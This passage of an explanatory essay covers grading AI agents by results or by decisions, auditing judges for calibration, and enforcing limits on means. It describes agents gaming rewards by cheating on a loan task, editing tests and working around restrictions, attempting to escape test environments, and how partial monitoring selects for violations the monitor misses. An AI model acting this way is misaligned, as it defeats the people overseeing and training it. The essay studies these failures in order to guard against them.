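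Comparing cases side by side is another way to reflect, and it removes some but not all of the disagreement. When Kneer and Machery's participants read about both mothers, most blamed them equally, but more than a third still assigned them different punishments.

Punishing by results is useful when it's hard to find out what a decision-maker knew. The city in the drawbridge example had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 to prevent a possible $1,000,000 flood. If the city must pay for every preventable flood, it has a reason to hire the operator whenever its engineers put the chance of a flood above 10%, and no court has to find out what the engineers thought, whereas paying only for bad decisions would give it a reason to hide a worrying estimate. The same argument supports making companies pay for the damage their agents do. But it doesn't imply that every flood follows from a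 bad decision, so a company's liability for damage shouldn't determine how its agent's decision is graded.

The two views also conflict less in guiding an agent than in grading one, because the agent must choose before it knows the result. Someone who thinks causing a death is far worse than nearly causing one can assign a very large loss to death. The agent then multiplies that loss by its probability, so the value fully affects its choice without any reference to luck. A rater who adds the same bonus for every success doesn't convey that value, because the bonus doesn't reflect the size of the loss.

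An agent still needs to know how people judge results, since it may have to advise a surgeon whose patient's family will judge the operation by its result. It can predict whether they will blame the surgeon without using their blame as the standard for its own choices.

### Using results to train the judges

Developers can combine the two kinds of judgment. Ought describes a system for advising a business that imitates decisions that looked good to people before they knew the results. It uses a model that predicts long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. If the predictions are wrong, the business still gets an option that a sensible person might have chosen.

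Developers can also use results to check the judges. Before each result is known, the judge records how likely the decision is to work. Of 100 independent decisions rated at 80%, 80 should succeed, give or take four. If only 55 do, the judge is too optimistic and needs retraining. This check doesn't penalize agents for bad luck, and hindsight can't change an estimate the judge has already recorded. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a model on final verdicts and it learned to find faulty steps, which gives some reason to think that judges can learn from results.

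This only works if the results are measured well. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who runs a prediction market on the loan task. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so give the cheating model high approval, even though the score measures the wrong thing. An audit therefore needs a better measure of results than the one used in training, such as an expert review of a sample of finished work several months later.

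Another compromise is to let the agent learn from real rewards over the next few steps and from approval for anything beyond them. Farquhar and colleagues expect that lengthening this horizon will generally make the agent more capable but also leave more room for cheating. The horizon should probably be no longer than the stretch of work that someone can check properly. For example, an agent that repairs software could learn from an hour of test results but need approval before redesigning the whole system.

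### Rules about means

Honesty and permission often work better as limits than as items in a score. Suppose an agent earns 200 points for doing a task properly and 300 for working around a restriction. With a penalty of 50, the violation still earns 250. If any violation that a monitor catches cancels the whole reward, the answer depends on how many it catches:

expected reward for violating = (1 − chance of being caught) × 300

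At a 20% chance of being caught, the violation is worth 240 on average, which is still more than honest work. The monitor has to catch more than a third of violations before honest work is worth more, and training will favour the kinds of violation it misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

It is safer to stop the action before it happens. After security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It built a similar classifier for training, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no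 access. The instruction still applies if the model finds a working connection, whereas the model would learn that a claim of no access was false.

Rules are less useful for caution, which comes in degrees. A rule against any risk of death would forbid the heart operation, and one that allowed risks up to 8% would also allow pointless operations. Somebody has to weigh the risk against the benefit in each case, which means judging the decision.

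### Where results can be the reward

Rewarding results directly makes sense when the agent can't influence how results are checked, the check covers what people care about, and any harm appears before grading. Few tasks fully meet all three conditions, so most need a mixture of judging results and judging decisions.

| Task | What checking the result can miss | A reasonable way to train |
|---|---|---|
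| Prove a theorem | Whether the formal statement is the intended one | Reward the proof checker's verdict after people approve the statement |
| Repair software | Edited tests and flaws that no test covers | Use tests the agent can't change, and have someone review the repair |
| Recommend a product | Better products that the customer never heard about | Compare the purchase with the full product table |
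| Advise on an operation | Whether a death was bad luck | Grade the advice against the known odds, and audit the judges over many patients |
| Plan policy for 30 years | Nearly everything, until it is too late | Grade the reasoning, and set firm limits on means |

A check that works for one model may not work for a more capable one, so developers have to keep testing it. Automated tests aren't enough if people don't act on the results. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which left the flaws in training for longer. It also advises evaluators to confirm that every task can be solved, because an agent that can't finish a task as intended will often look for another way.
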